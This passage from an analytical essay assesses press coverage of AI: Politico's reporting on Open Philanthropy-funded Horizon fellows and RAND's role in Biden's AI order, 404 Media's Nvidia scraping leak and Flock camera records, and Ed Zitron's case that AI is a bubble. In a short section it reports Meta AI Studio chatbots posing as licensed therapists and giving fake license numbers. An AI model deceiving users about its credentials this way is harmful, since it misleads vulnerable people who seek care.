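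Levine told Politico that Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation, until they could set up their own legal entity, and that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave a fuller defense a few weeks later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He called the relationship "really hands-off" and said that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes.

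Zwetsloot's examples partly support him. One fellow helped run a federal program that handed out free COVID tests and masks, and others worked on auditing AI tools for equity or on biotechnology research in Russia. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, well below what an AI company would pay. Zwetsloot also denied that people from AI companies necessarily favor them, since some are quite critical of what they saw there.

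But the foundation had influenced who applied. In its call for applications to the first class, Open Philanthropy described managing the "long-term societal impacts" of technologies such as AI as one of its top priorities, and asked for people with an interest or expertise in those impacts. In this way, a funder can change what an office pays attention to without telling a fellow what to write. Horizon's rule against donors with specific policy goals doesn't prevent this, though it would prevent cruder influence.

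Zwetsloot said that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one funder among several. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About 39% of that was a single grant from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple whose money Open Philanthropy was set up to give away. Another 58% came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage accounts for donors and pass the money on without having to name them. The Maurice Amado Foundation, one of the two other supporters named in the Chronicle's interview, gave $25,000. Horizon may well have many donors, as it says, but the filings don't show who most of them are.

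### RAND and Biden's executive order

Bordelon had better evidence of influence in mid-December. In "Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order," he reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that has advised the US government since the 1940s, had helped write the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

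As evidence, Bordelon quoted RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who said at an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. Bordelon also reported that RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. A RAND spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, did not deny the work. He described RAND's job as doing research and sharing it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023).

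Whether this was improper depends mostly on who had the ideas first. An unnamed AI researcher told Bordelon that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have helped the administration carry out its own priorities, and that this made it an "influence operation." Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the remark. RAND later said that its researchers gave technical advice in response to requests from policymakers, and that Matheny had no role in crafting the order. These accounts could both be true, since officials often ask think tanks for recommendations and then adopt them. The researcher's objection would apply to much of the work think tanks exist to do.

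Open Philanthropy gave RAND two gifts in 2023, both to be spent at Matheny's discretion. The first, of $5.5 million, went to a policy training program and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The second, of $10.5 million, also supported RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. DailyAI described the gifts as "earmarked for AI and biosecurity projects," which doesn't seem to fit the graduate school or the China center.

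The foundation made the larger gift in October, the month Biden signed the order, so it can hardly have paid for much of the drafting. The April gift could have, because the research fund was meant to produce information for policymakers. RAND might also have done the same work without either gift. Matheny had worked on technology and security in the White House before he went to RAND, and he had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. The foundation may have backed him because he already held these views, in which case the money expanded his work without changing its direction.

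Bordelon showed that Open Philanthropy funded RAND and that RAND influenced the order, but not that the order would have been different without the foundation's money, which would be hard for a reporter to establish. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The letter to the standards agency

Biden's order gave much of the technical work on AI safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards. NIST was creating an AI Safety Institute, which would fund outside research. On December 26 Bordelon published "Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank." The think tank was RAND. Six members of the House science committee, three from each party, had sent the warning in a letter to NIST's director on December 14.

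In the letter, the members criticized AI safety research, writing that its findings "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert critics. They objected that researchers disagreed about basic definitions, and they wanted NIST to hold anyone it funded to the usual scientific standards. They also asked for a briefing on how the agency would award the money.

RAND's place in the lawmakers' complaint is less clear than DailyAI's headline suggests. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) covered the letter without mentioning RAND or Open Philanthropy. The signatories' own announcement, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, did not mention them either. In the passages both quoted, the members complained about a research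 field and about money that NIST was still preparing to award. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) then described the complaint as one about "groups like RAND." The members may well have had RAND in mind.

The letter is also hard to count as a result of the RAND stories, because the members sent it before Bordelon published either of them, though two months after his story on Horizon. The members did not want to stop the institute's work, either. In February 2024, three of the six, Reps. Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined a request to give it another $10 million, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens's office.

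### The culture clash and the effective altruists' objections

Bordelon ended the year with "When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington," about a culture clash between effective altruists and Washington's established technology policy circles. Such a story depends on the impressions of people who were there and can't show who changed which policy. In February 2024 he published "AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Ramp up Lobbying." Lobbying is easier to write about than fellowships because lobbyists have to register and disclose their subjects, so reporters don't have to infer that they want to influence legislation.

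Effective altruists discussed the series at length online, and many disliked it. One complaint was that the October story left readers thinking the movement was secretly gaining influence in government, when the foundation had published its grants and the fellows' names. This is fair criticism of the headline, which used "took over Washington" to describe a few dozen advisers at most. It is less fair to the reporting, because a public grants database doesn't show a voter in South Dakota who pays the person advising her senator.

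They also objected to how little the October story said about the reasons for worrying about AI. Venkatasubramanian had told Bordelon that some people wanted to focus only on long-term risk because of "Terminator, blah blah blah," and asked what the claims were based on, how likely they were and how certain anyone could be. Effective altruists answered that they had written enormous amounts on each question, and that a reporter could have found it in minutes. One of them disagreed, saying that most of that writing was full of jargon, addressed people who already accepted the conclusion, and offered arguments where outsiders would want data.

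The effective altruists had a point here. Bordelon could report on who pays congressional staff without settling whether AI is dangerous, but he also reported critics' fear that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from "more immediate rules." How bad that would be depends on how real the long-term risks are, so readers needed some account of why serious people believed in them.

Their last objection was about double standards. One of them guessed, with 70% confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky in an honest comparison with the other companies and foundations that court legislators and advise on bills. That may be right, but Bordelon also covered the industry critically. On December 3, between the Horizon and RAND stories, he reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were paying for influential congressional aides who worked on AI, which is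 much the same criticism. A year earlier, Politico had reported that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration. An effective altruist who compiled a list of Bordelon's articles concluded that he was no harder on the movement than on his other subjects.

### The sums on each side

The complaint about double standards is stronger if the industry spends far more. The available figures suggest that it does, although they measure different things.

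| Who paid | For what | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | The first class of technology policy fellows, 2022 | $2.9 million |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND, at its chief executive's discretion, 2023 | $16 million |
| Good Ventures | Horizon, 2023 | $11.8 million |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Lobbying the federal government, 2022 | Nearly $69 million |

By Lazzaro's figure for federal lobbying in 2022, the five companies spent about 24 times as much as the foundation spent on that year's fellows. The 2023 gifts to RAND and Horizon, which total $27.8 million, narrow the gap considerably. The companies also lobbied on taxes, antitrust, privacy and other issues, and nobody has separated out the part about AI. Some of the foundation's money also had little to do with AI legislation. A fair comparison would need the amounts each side spent on AI policy alone, which these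 records don't provide.

Spending is also a poor measure of access. A lobbyist has to ask for a meeting with a senator's staff, while a fellow works in the office every day and may stay on. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished the program had remained in policy or public service. The assessment presented this as a success, and it is one for a program meant to bring technical people into government. Their staying also means a fairly small grant can have effects long after the money runs out.

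The industry has since added campaign money, and by 2025 it was funding $100 million super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The backers of the main network, Leading the Future, include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The foundation's fellowships look modest beside those sums, whatever the balance was in 2023.

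### How others used the series

Several outlets that repeated the October story exaggerated its claims. In *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, the far-right magazine *The New American* took the story as evidence that "deep-pocketed companies" were stoking fear of AI to get policies that would increase their profits. But Bordelon had written about a foundation funded by a couple who made their fortune at Facebook.

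In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar mistake in an official letter to Matheny. His letter, which repeatedly cites Bordelon's articles, described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but the $30 million grant of 2017 went from the foundation to OpenAI. Cruz also portrayed the executive order as an attempt to control speech and linked it to RAND's earlier research on misinformation. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the drafting, identify everyone who had worked on the order, and list its federal grants and contracts on AI and misinformation.

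One useful piece of evidence in the letter is Cruz's claim that the order included all six policy recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. If it is correct, it supports Bordelon's account of RAND's influence, although the overlap could also exist because officials and think tanks had been discussing the same ideas all year. Alstott also made his recommendations at a public hearing, which would be unusual for a secret campaign.

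The critics in Bordelon's first story feared that talk of catastrophe would delay rules on the harms AI was already causing, while Cruz thought the government was making too many rules and that they would discourage innovation. Both arguments drew on the same facts about funding, and neither depended on showing what a particular fellow had done.

*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes how allies of accelerationists tried to persuade the press that effective altruists were influencing the Biden administration and Democratic staff in Congress, sometimes without those officials knowing it. As an example of such influence, it cites Politico's report that Horizon had funded fellows in Democratic Senate offices. It leaves out Rounds and Young, who are Republicans, which makes the program look more partisan than it was. Tani doesn't suggest that accelerationists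 were behind Bordelon's reporting.

Tani also reported that the stories "bothered" Open Philanthropy. In 2025 the foundation brought in more communications staff with political experience and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. He mentions these changes directly after the Politico stories but offers no evidence that the foundation changed its name to escape bad press.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, returned to Horizon in November 2025 with Robert Schmad's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. By its count, the institute had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices. The article added one kind of evidence to Politico's, Horizon's own profiles of its fellows. One profile described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls," the limits on selling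 advanced chips to China that many effective altruists favor. Another fellow had researched export controls at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government.

These profiles show that fellows worked on policies their funders care about, but not that the fellows changed those policies, which national security hawks with no interest in effective altruism also support. Schmad came closest to linking a fellow to a specific bill when he wrote about the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025. Schmad asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill and got no answer. Congressional offices often ignore reporters' questions, so this silence is very weak evidence, and Schmad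 had not established the "secured influence" in the headline.

Horizon told Schmad that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum" and that their hosts decide what work they do. A person close to the institute added that some fellows are skeptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. Eight days later the Washington Examiner ran *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, about a program for journalists that had some of the same funders. In May 2026 it traced the origins of Humans First, a campaign on AI aimed at Trump's supporters, to effective altruists.

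## 404 Media's reporting from leaks, records and product tests

Politico's reporting on Open Philanthropy was weakest where Bordelon had to show that a grant had affected a bill. Reporters at 404 Media usually try to show what a company or a police department did, which is simpler to prove. They work from leaked messages, public records and their own product tests. As Cox wrote in *Support CYBER JOURNALISM With Our Cyber Monday Sale* (2026), "we reveal how tech is impacting humans *today*."

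### Reporters as owners

The four founders each put about $1,000 into the company in 2023. The money paid for a web address, email accounts and publishing software, and the founders lived on their savings, 404 Media (2024) wrote in a first-anniversary post. Because they own the company, no publisher can order them to drop a story. They also do jobs that newspapers normally keep away from reporters. Cox, for instance, works closely with one of the site's advertising partners, 404 Media wrote in 2025.

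404 Media spends some of its subscription money directly on investigations. As an example, its founders cited the cost of testing "a sketchy AI-image service" and then reporting on it.

The founders discuss their reporting in a weekly series, "Behind the Blog." Cox says it covers how they reported that week's stories "or just whatever is on our minds," and one installment promised to discuss going into the woods and a tofu sandwich. Few news outlets talk this freely about how they work. But only paying members can read most of each post, so a skeptical reader, or an employee of the company in the story, is unlikely to see the explanation.

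The site's "FOIA Forum" is probably more useful for checking its work. In these online events, the reporters teach subscribers to file requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that gives the public access to government records. By the first anniversary, readers had used the lessons to obtain documents. In September 2026 the site was asking police around the country for records on license plate cameras made by Axon, and it showed readers how to send the same requests. Anyone who doubts a story based on public records can request those records too, which is impossible with a leak.

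### The Nvidia leak

In August 2024 Samantha Cole, one of 404 Media's founders, reported on a large leak from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* drew on emails, documents and internal Slack conversations. The leaked material described a project called Cosmos, for which employees were collecting enormous numbers of videos to train an AI model that Nvidia had not yet released.

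Nvidia was using 20 to 30 virtual machines, rented from Amazon, to download 80 years (about 700,000 hours) of video a day, according to TechSpot. The programmer Simon Willison added in his summary that most of it came from YouTube and that the machines kept changing their internet addresses. He put the total at millions of videos, perhaps hundreds of millions (Willison, 2024). Digital Trends' *Nvidia reportedly caught scraping AI data from Netflix and YouTube (again)* traces the phrase "human lifetime" in 404 Media's headline to an email by Ming-Yu Liu, the Nvidia vice president who was leading the project.

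A former Nvidia employee, speaking anonymously, also told Cole that the company had asked staff to scrape Netflix and YouTube. (Digital Trends wrongly attributed this to several "unnamed former Nvidia employees.") Nvidia's response removed most of the remaining doubt that the messages were real, because the company defended the practice they described. It told 404 Media that it was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law."

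In the messages, employees also asked whether they could legally use YouTube videos and academic datasets compiled for research. Managers replied that they had clearance from the highest levels of the company. Nvidia therefore went ahead knowing that the legality was in question, which nobody could have learned by testing the finished model.

Willison called the scraping itself not "at all surprising," since AI companies commonly train on material they haven't licensed. He was more interested in what the emails showed about how engineers choose training data. His criticism of the story's news value is reasonable, but people in the industry can know about scraping without a YouTuber being able to prove it in court. 404 Media also has its own stake in the subject. In a notice above the article, the site told readers that its work was not meant for "AI scrapers, bots, or a search algorithm."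 That stake might have made the story more attractive to the site, but it doesn't affect whether the Slack messages are real.

Nine days after the story, a YouTuber named David Millette sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, as Cole reported in *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation* (2024). Millette dropped the case in March 2025. 404 Media had listed the suit among its results on its first anniversary, and it did so again on its second, five months after Millette dropped the case, without mentioning that he had. Its Cyber Monday appeal in November 2026 still linked to Cole's article about the suit as evidence that the site has "triggered" lawsuits.

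In November 2025 the owners of the YouTube channel h3h3 Productions and two golf channels filed a proposed class action against Nvidia. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) notes that their complaint cites the internal messages 404 Media had published. Law360's *Nvidia Faces More Allegations Of YouTube AI Scraping* (2025) reports that the complaint includes a screenshot of a Slack channel called #cosmos-dataset-creation and alleges that Nvidia reported downloading 38.5 million video URLs by May 2024.

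The YouTubers are suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking some of the digital locks on protected works. They did not sue for infringement because American owners generally need a registered copyright to do so, and they acknowledge that most YouTube videos don't have one. In February 2026 Nvidia asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to Kim (2026), in *Nvidia Says YouTubers' AI Scraping Suit Undermines Fair Use*, the company argues that the act doesn't ban getting around measures that only prevent copying, which leaves the public free to make fair use of a work. If Nvidia is right, it could win even if it did everything described in the leaked messages.

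The YouTubers filed an amended complaint that March, according to MLex's *Amended US complaint against Nvidia over YouTube scraping filed by plaintiffs* (2026). Judges have let similar suits against other companies go ahead. A California judge found it plausible that TikTok's owner had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A New York judge refused to dismiss a case against Runway, a video AI company whose scraping 404 Media had also covered from a leak in 2024 (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*). Apple must face a similar claim, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). These rulings are encouraging for the YouTubers, but at this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

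### Searches of police cameras

404 Media's stories about Flock draw on records of police searches. Flock runs a nationwide network of AI-enabled cameras that read license plates, and police departments can search one another's cameras. Each search is logged, and the public can request the logs, though departments sometimes refuse. 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was accessing the network with the help of local police. It also reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country for a woman who had a self-administered abortion.

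According to 404 Media, its reporting had led to several actions by August 2025. One police department blocked outsiders from its cameras after learning that they were using them for immigration searches. Austin banned Flock and cited the site's reporting. Illinois law forbids some of this sharing, and the Illinois secretary of state began investigating a suburban Chicago department whose data the Texas officer's search had reached. Flock said it had cut off 47 agencies from Illinois data, and Congress opened an investigation of the company. The list comes from a 404 Media post that asks for subscriptions, but most of the items are official acts that anyone can look up. Flock's decision is especially good evidence for the reporting, because a company has little reason to cut off its customers over a story it can show to be false.

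Logs are less helpful on motive. An entry can show that an officer looked for a car and what reason he gave, but not what he would have done on finding the driver. An officer can also hide his purpose by typing something vague, so counts of immigration searches taken from such logs are more likely to be too low than too high.

The Flock stories also have little to do with how good AI is. Software that reads license plates is enough to build the network, and the harm comes from who may search it and for what. A reader could accept 404 Media's reporting on Flock and still believe either that AI is a bubble or that superintelligence will arrive next year.

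### Trying the product

Some of 404 Media's findings come from examining the output of AI products. In 2025 the site reported that chatbots in Meta's AI Studio were posing as therapists and supplying fake license numbers and credentials. This kind of evidence is practical for a small newsroom to gather because a reporter can ask a chatbot for its license number and look it up without knowing how a language model works.

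The list below gives this finding and several others from 404 Media's second year.

| What 404 Media reported | What followed, by its account |
|---|---|
| An AI-powered Coca-Cola ad got basic facts wrong and fabricated quotations from authors | Coca-Cola took down the ad |
| 100,000 people were using a Telegram bot that made AI sex videos of anyone, without consent | Telegram shut down the bot |
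| Low-quality books were flooding public libraries' e-book collections | A library e-book service said it would remove AI slop |
| People were using the site Civitai to make nonconsensual sexual images | Civitai banned AI models designed to depict real people |
| Meta's chatbots posed as licensed therapists | Four senators demanded answers, and digital rights groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission |

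The reporting got the fastest results where one company could easily fix the problem itself. Coca-Cola lost nothing by deleting an ad that had embarrassed it. Telegram can shut down a bot, but that doesn't stop anyone from starting another. The Meta story led to questions from senators and a complaint to a regulator, but neither obliges the company to change its chatbots.

404 Media can be imprecise about cause and effect. In 2024 it claimed to have "forced Microsoft" to stop people from using the company's tools to make explicit images of Taylor Swift, and a year later it said that Congress had opened its Flock investigation "because of our reporting." It is more careful about Civitai, saying only that the ban came after 404 Media had "repeatedly shown" the abuse. Companies often change a policy for several reasons. Austin's decision is the easiest to attribute to the reporting because the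 city did so itself.

These tests don't show how often the products fail. One conversation with a fake therapist proves that a Meta chatbot will do this, which was reason enough to publish because anyone could open the product on a phone. To learn how often it happens, and whether the problem was getting better or worse, someone would have to ask many chatbots the same questions and repeat the test after each update. Reporters also choose what to test, as Brown did with Devin, so a regular reader could end up with an accurate list of failures but a poor sense of how the products usually behave.

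### A story about AI succeeding

The founders are open about what they think of AI. Cole was a guest on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 in August 2024. In *Newsrooms Pivot to Bullshit*, Bender and Hanna (2024) welcomed her as someone whose work they discuss nearly every week. Cole called AI "a bubble" that was about to burst, though it had not burst by late 2026. She also said that ChatGPT was "wrong a lot."

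Cole did name one use she liked, automatic transcription of interviews. Bender replied that this was an application of machine learning, not AI, and Cole withdrew the example and concluded that AI had no use in her working day. Bender made the distinction because a reporter can check a transcript against the recording. But she also explained that transcription software uses language models. AI will always look useless if critics stop calling a tool AI once it works well.

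An October 2026 article suggests that 404 Media reports AI's successes without playing them down, despite the way its founders talk. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, covered the end of decomp.dev, a site for people who decompile video games. Companies sell games as machine code, which people can hardly read. Decompilers reconstruct source code they can read and change, to fix the game, move it to other machines or learn how its makers did things. In "matching" decompilation, the most demanding version, the new code has to compile into the same program as the original. The site's pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, wrote that a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

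Encounter said recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were "significantly better at following complex directions" and at writing natural code. But people were also taking unfinished volunteer projects, having AI "finish" them, and contributing nothing back. Encounter called these copies "hostile forks" and said the community side of decompilation "has been broken."

Other outlets wrote different headlines from the same statement. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* blamed "a wave of low-effort AI slop." 404 Media takes credit for establishing "AI slop" as a genre and could easily have used that headline, but Koebler's headline said the community was shutting down "Because AI Has Made It Too Easy."

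If anything, Koebler exaggerated what AI could do. He wrote that recent models had made decompiling a game "trivially easy." In the passage he then quoted, Encounter said that AI speeds up the work significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews." Encounter said that anyone with a subscription could now produce a basic port, meaning a version that runs on another machine.

VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) explains the difference between porting and decompilation more fully. Encounter considered porting "relatively easy" by comparison, especially with existing tools, and complained that fans were using "decomp" to mean any PC port. The quick AI versions often leave their makers with no understanding of the code, although many volunteers worked mainly to understand it. VGC also reports that Encounter blamed "bad actors" who abused the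 projects' openness more than AI itself.

Koebler's headline also describes the partial closure of a website that tracked the community's projects as the shutdown of the community itself. Four days later, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that the site had hidden its public list and stopped taking new entries but would keep tracking existing projects on their own pages. These are ordinary headline problems, and Koebler quoted enough of the statement for a careful reader to notice the discrepancy. But they exaggerate AI's effects, so Vinsel's term criti-hype describes the article's faults better than a refusal to admit that AI works.

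One article can't establish how 404 Media treats AI's successes in general, and the success in this one hurt people. The volunteers lost something they had built together, and Koebler also discusses small game developers who say that people are using AI to clone their work. The site had already covered those developers in "AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever." A story about a capable AI that hurts someone fits easily into 404 Media's reporting on what technology does to people, so a better test would be how it covers an AI system that helps a doctor find a tumor.

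Koebler had weaker evidence when he moved from the website to the future of software. He described mostly working AI-made clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's products, which had appeared over the previous few days, and called the trend "potentially destabilizing." His main source was Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open source software and said that "all I am hearing" from engineers is that selling software by subscription is dying as a business. As evidence of gloom among developers, Koebler linked to a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He may well be right, since AI's ability to write software had improved enormously by then. But secondhand talk and a forum thread are much weaker evidence than 404 Media requires when it accuses a company of something. Estimating how clones will affect the software business would require sales figures, and probably a few years.

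Leaks can be more informative on this point, because companies write down their plans. The Nvidia messages described a model that the public could not yet use and the data engineers thought it needed. By the time the YouTubers sued fifteen months later, Cosmos was central to several Nvidia services.

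## Ed Zitron's case that AI is a financial bubble

Ed Zitron has also published leaked documents, mostly about AI companies' revenue and spending. He argues that these companies spend far more than their customers will ever pay, and that the crash will hurt people who have never used a chatbot. He is an unlikely critic because he runs a public relations firm, EZPR, whose clients include AI companies. In *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a Wired profile first published online in October 2025, Craggs (2026) asked whether his attacks had lost the firm any business. Zitron said they hadn't, though one client thought he was being a little mean to Sam Altman.

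*The growing Ed Zitron media empire* (Roush, 2025) quotes the profile, which calls Zitron a "go-to source for AI naysaying" and says Slate and the public radio station WNYC had called on him to discuss the bubble. Longreads (2025) highlighted what the profile called an obvious contradiction, that he earns part of his living publicizing AI companies. This work is awkward for him, but it can hardly explain his views, because those clients would presumably prefer him to be more optimistic about AI. His newsletter gives him a stronger financial reason to keep predicting a collapse.

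### From the price of an answer to a crash

Zitron starts with inference, the computing a trained model does each time it answers someone. A company trains a model once but pays for inference whenever a customer uses it. Zitron argues that OpenAI's inference bill grows at least as fast as its revenue, so finding more customers won't make the company profitable.

Zitron then looks at subscriptions, which charge a flat monthly price however much computing a customer uses. He found people on OpenAI's $200-a-month plan who had used between $1,000 and $2,000 worth of computing in a week. Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest guests but can still make a profit overall. She is right that a few heavy users don't reveal average use. If Zitron's figures are list prices, they also include any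 margin OpenAI charges.

Business customers increasingly pay by the token, the small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. In Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, Zitron writes that OpenAI and Anthropic moved companies to token billing only in early 2026, and that several of those companies then used up a year's budget in a few months. He expects their spending to fall because executives can't show a return on it or predict what a task will cost. But he also describes token billing as "paying the actual costs of AI." If so, the AI companies no longer lose money on these customers, and his argument has to depend on how much these customers keep buying.

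Zitron next examines who buys from the hyperscalers, the giant companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that rent out computing power. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures showing that Microsoft had about $34 billion of AI revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. OpenAI paid $24.1 billion of it, or 71%. In the following quarter, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $10 billion, roughly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Zitron also cites The Information's finding that OpenAI and Anthropic account for over $1 trillion of the future revenue that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have under contract. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on investors' money, so the hyperscalers' AI sales depend partly on whether investors keep funding them.

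Zitron expects a collapse partly because the companies have promised to spend so much. Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists over $895 billion in commitments, about $435 billion of which it can't cancel. Zitron also cites a Federal Reserve report for a further $3 trillion that the big technology companies owe or have guaranteed but do not carry on their balance sheets, including about $1 trillion in leases that have yet to begin. He argues that if OpenAI or Anthropic can't pay, the hyperscalers will be left with the buildings and chips they ordered for those two companies.

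He adds these sums to about $718 billion that OpenAI has promised to Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and gets "a little over $4.6 trillion in obligations." That total is a poor guide to possible losses because it can count the same money twice. If Anthropic promises to pay Google for computing, and Google promises to pay a landlord for the data center that will provide it, the total includes both promises, even though Google would pay the landlord with Anthropic's money. The individual figures are better sourced than the total and are alarming on their own.

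The last step in Zitron's case is that the damage would spread to people outside the industry. In *AI Had Better Work Out*, Zitron (2026) calculates that nine companies whose share prices depend on AI spending make up about 46.5% of the Nasdaq 100, a major index of American shares. According to Federal Reserve data, shares accounted for 37.9% of American household wealth in the second quarter of 2026. He took his title from a warning by Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that "we're going to have a problem" if AI doesn't work out. Many people in finance share Zitron's concern about concentration but not his opinion of chatbots.

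### The payments to Microsoft

In November 2025, Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* reported figures from documents on OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. The figures covered OpenAI's spending on inference through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and its payments under an agreement that reportedly entitles Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Zitron did not say what kind of documents they were or who had shown them to him, though he regularly invites people in the industry to send him information.

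| Period | Inference on Azure | Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Revenue implied by a 20% share | Revenue in earlier press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.77 billion | $493.8 million | $2.47 billion | $3.7 billion |
| First half of 2025 | $5.02 billion | $454.7 million | $2.27 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $3.65 billion | $411.1 million | $2.06 billion | None given |

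If the last two columns measured the same thing, OpenAI had been earning far less than people thought and spending about twice its revenue on inference. Altman had recently said revenue was "well more" than $13 billion a year, according to *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025). Zitron wrote that he saw no way for OpenAI to reach $13 billion in 2025 and no basis for Altman's statement.

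Before publishing, Zitron discussed the data with a Financial Times reporter. OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment to the newspaper, so neither confirmed the figures. An unnamed source provided stronger support by explaining to TechCrunch what the payments covered, treating the numbers as real. According to Villpress' *OpenAI Leaked Documents Reveal the Scale of Its Payments to Microsoft*, the same source said that OpenAI pays for inference largely in cash, while Microsoft credits cover most of its training. A large inference bill therefore uses up money that OpenAI has to raise or earn.

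The revenue estimate of $4.33 billion comes from dividing the $865.9 million Microsoft received from OpenAI in the first nine months of 2025 by 0.20. This assumes that OpenAI shares exactly 20% of all its revenue with Microsoft, that $865.9 million is Microsoft's entire share, and that the payments belong to the same months as the sales. Zitron later supported the last assumption by adding that the documents used accrual accounting.

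The assumption that the leaked figures were the whole share appears to be wrong. Microsoft also owes OpenAI roughly 20% of what it earns from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. TechCrunch's source said that the leaked figures were what remained after Microsoft subtracted those payments, as KnowTechie and ForkLog both reported. Dividing a net payment by 20% therefore underestimates OpenAI's revenue. Zitron had allowed for some of this by writing "at least" before most of his estimates and listing the royalties as something that could be missing, but he ignored that caveat when he doubted the $13 billion figure.

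Zitron himself published the evidence that his estimate of OpenAI's revenue was too low. In June 2026 he obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times independently verified. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025. If revenue for the first nine months had been $4.33 billion, as he had estimated, OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion in the last three. But its monthly revenue had reached only about $2 billion by the end of the year, according to Zhao (2026), in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿*, a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's report. The last quarter can therefore hardly have brought in more than $6 billion, so Zitron's estimate was too low by at least $2.7 billion.

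Subtracting what Microsoft owed OpenAI may not explain the entire gap. A 20% share of the $4.3 billion reported for the first half of 2025 would be $860 million, or $405 million more than the documents showed. But Microsoft paid OpenAI only $303 million in the whole year, according to the audited accounts. The accounts may leave out sums that the companies had already offset against each other, or some of OpenAI's sales may have been exempt from the share.

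The leaked inference figures are harder to judge. Zitron's documents showed that OpenAI had spent $8.67 billion on inference on Azure by September 2025, but its audited cost of revenue (what it spent to provide the products it sold) was $7.5 billion for the whole year, of which Microsoft charged $6.05 billion. Both figures can be right if OpenAI counted some inference as something else, such as research. Microsoft charged it $10.59 billion for research and development, which Zitron took to be mostly training.

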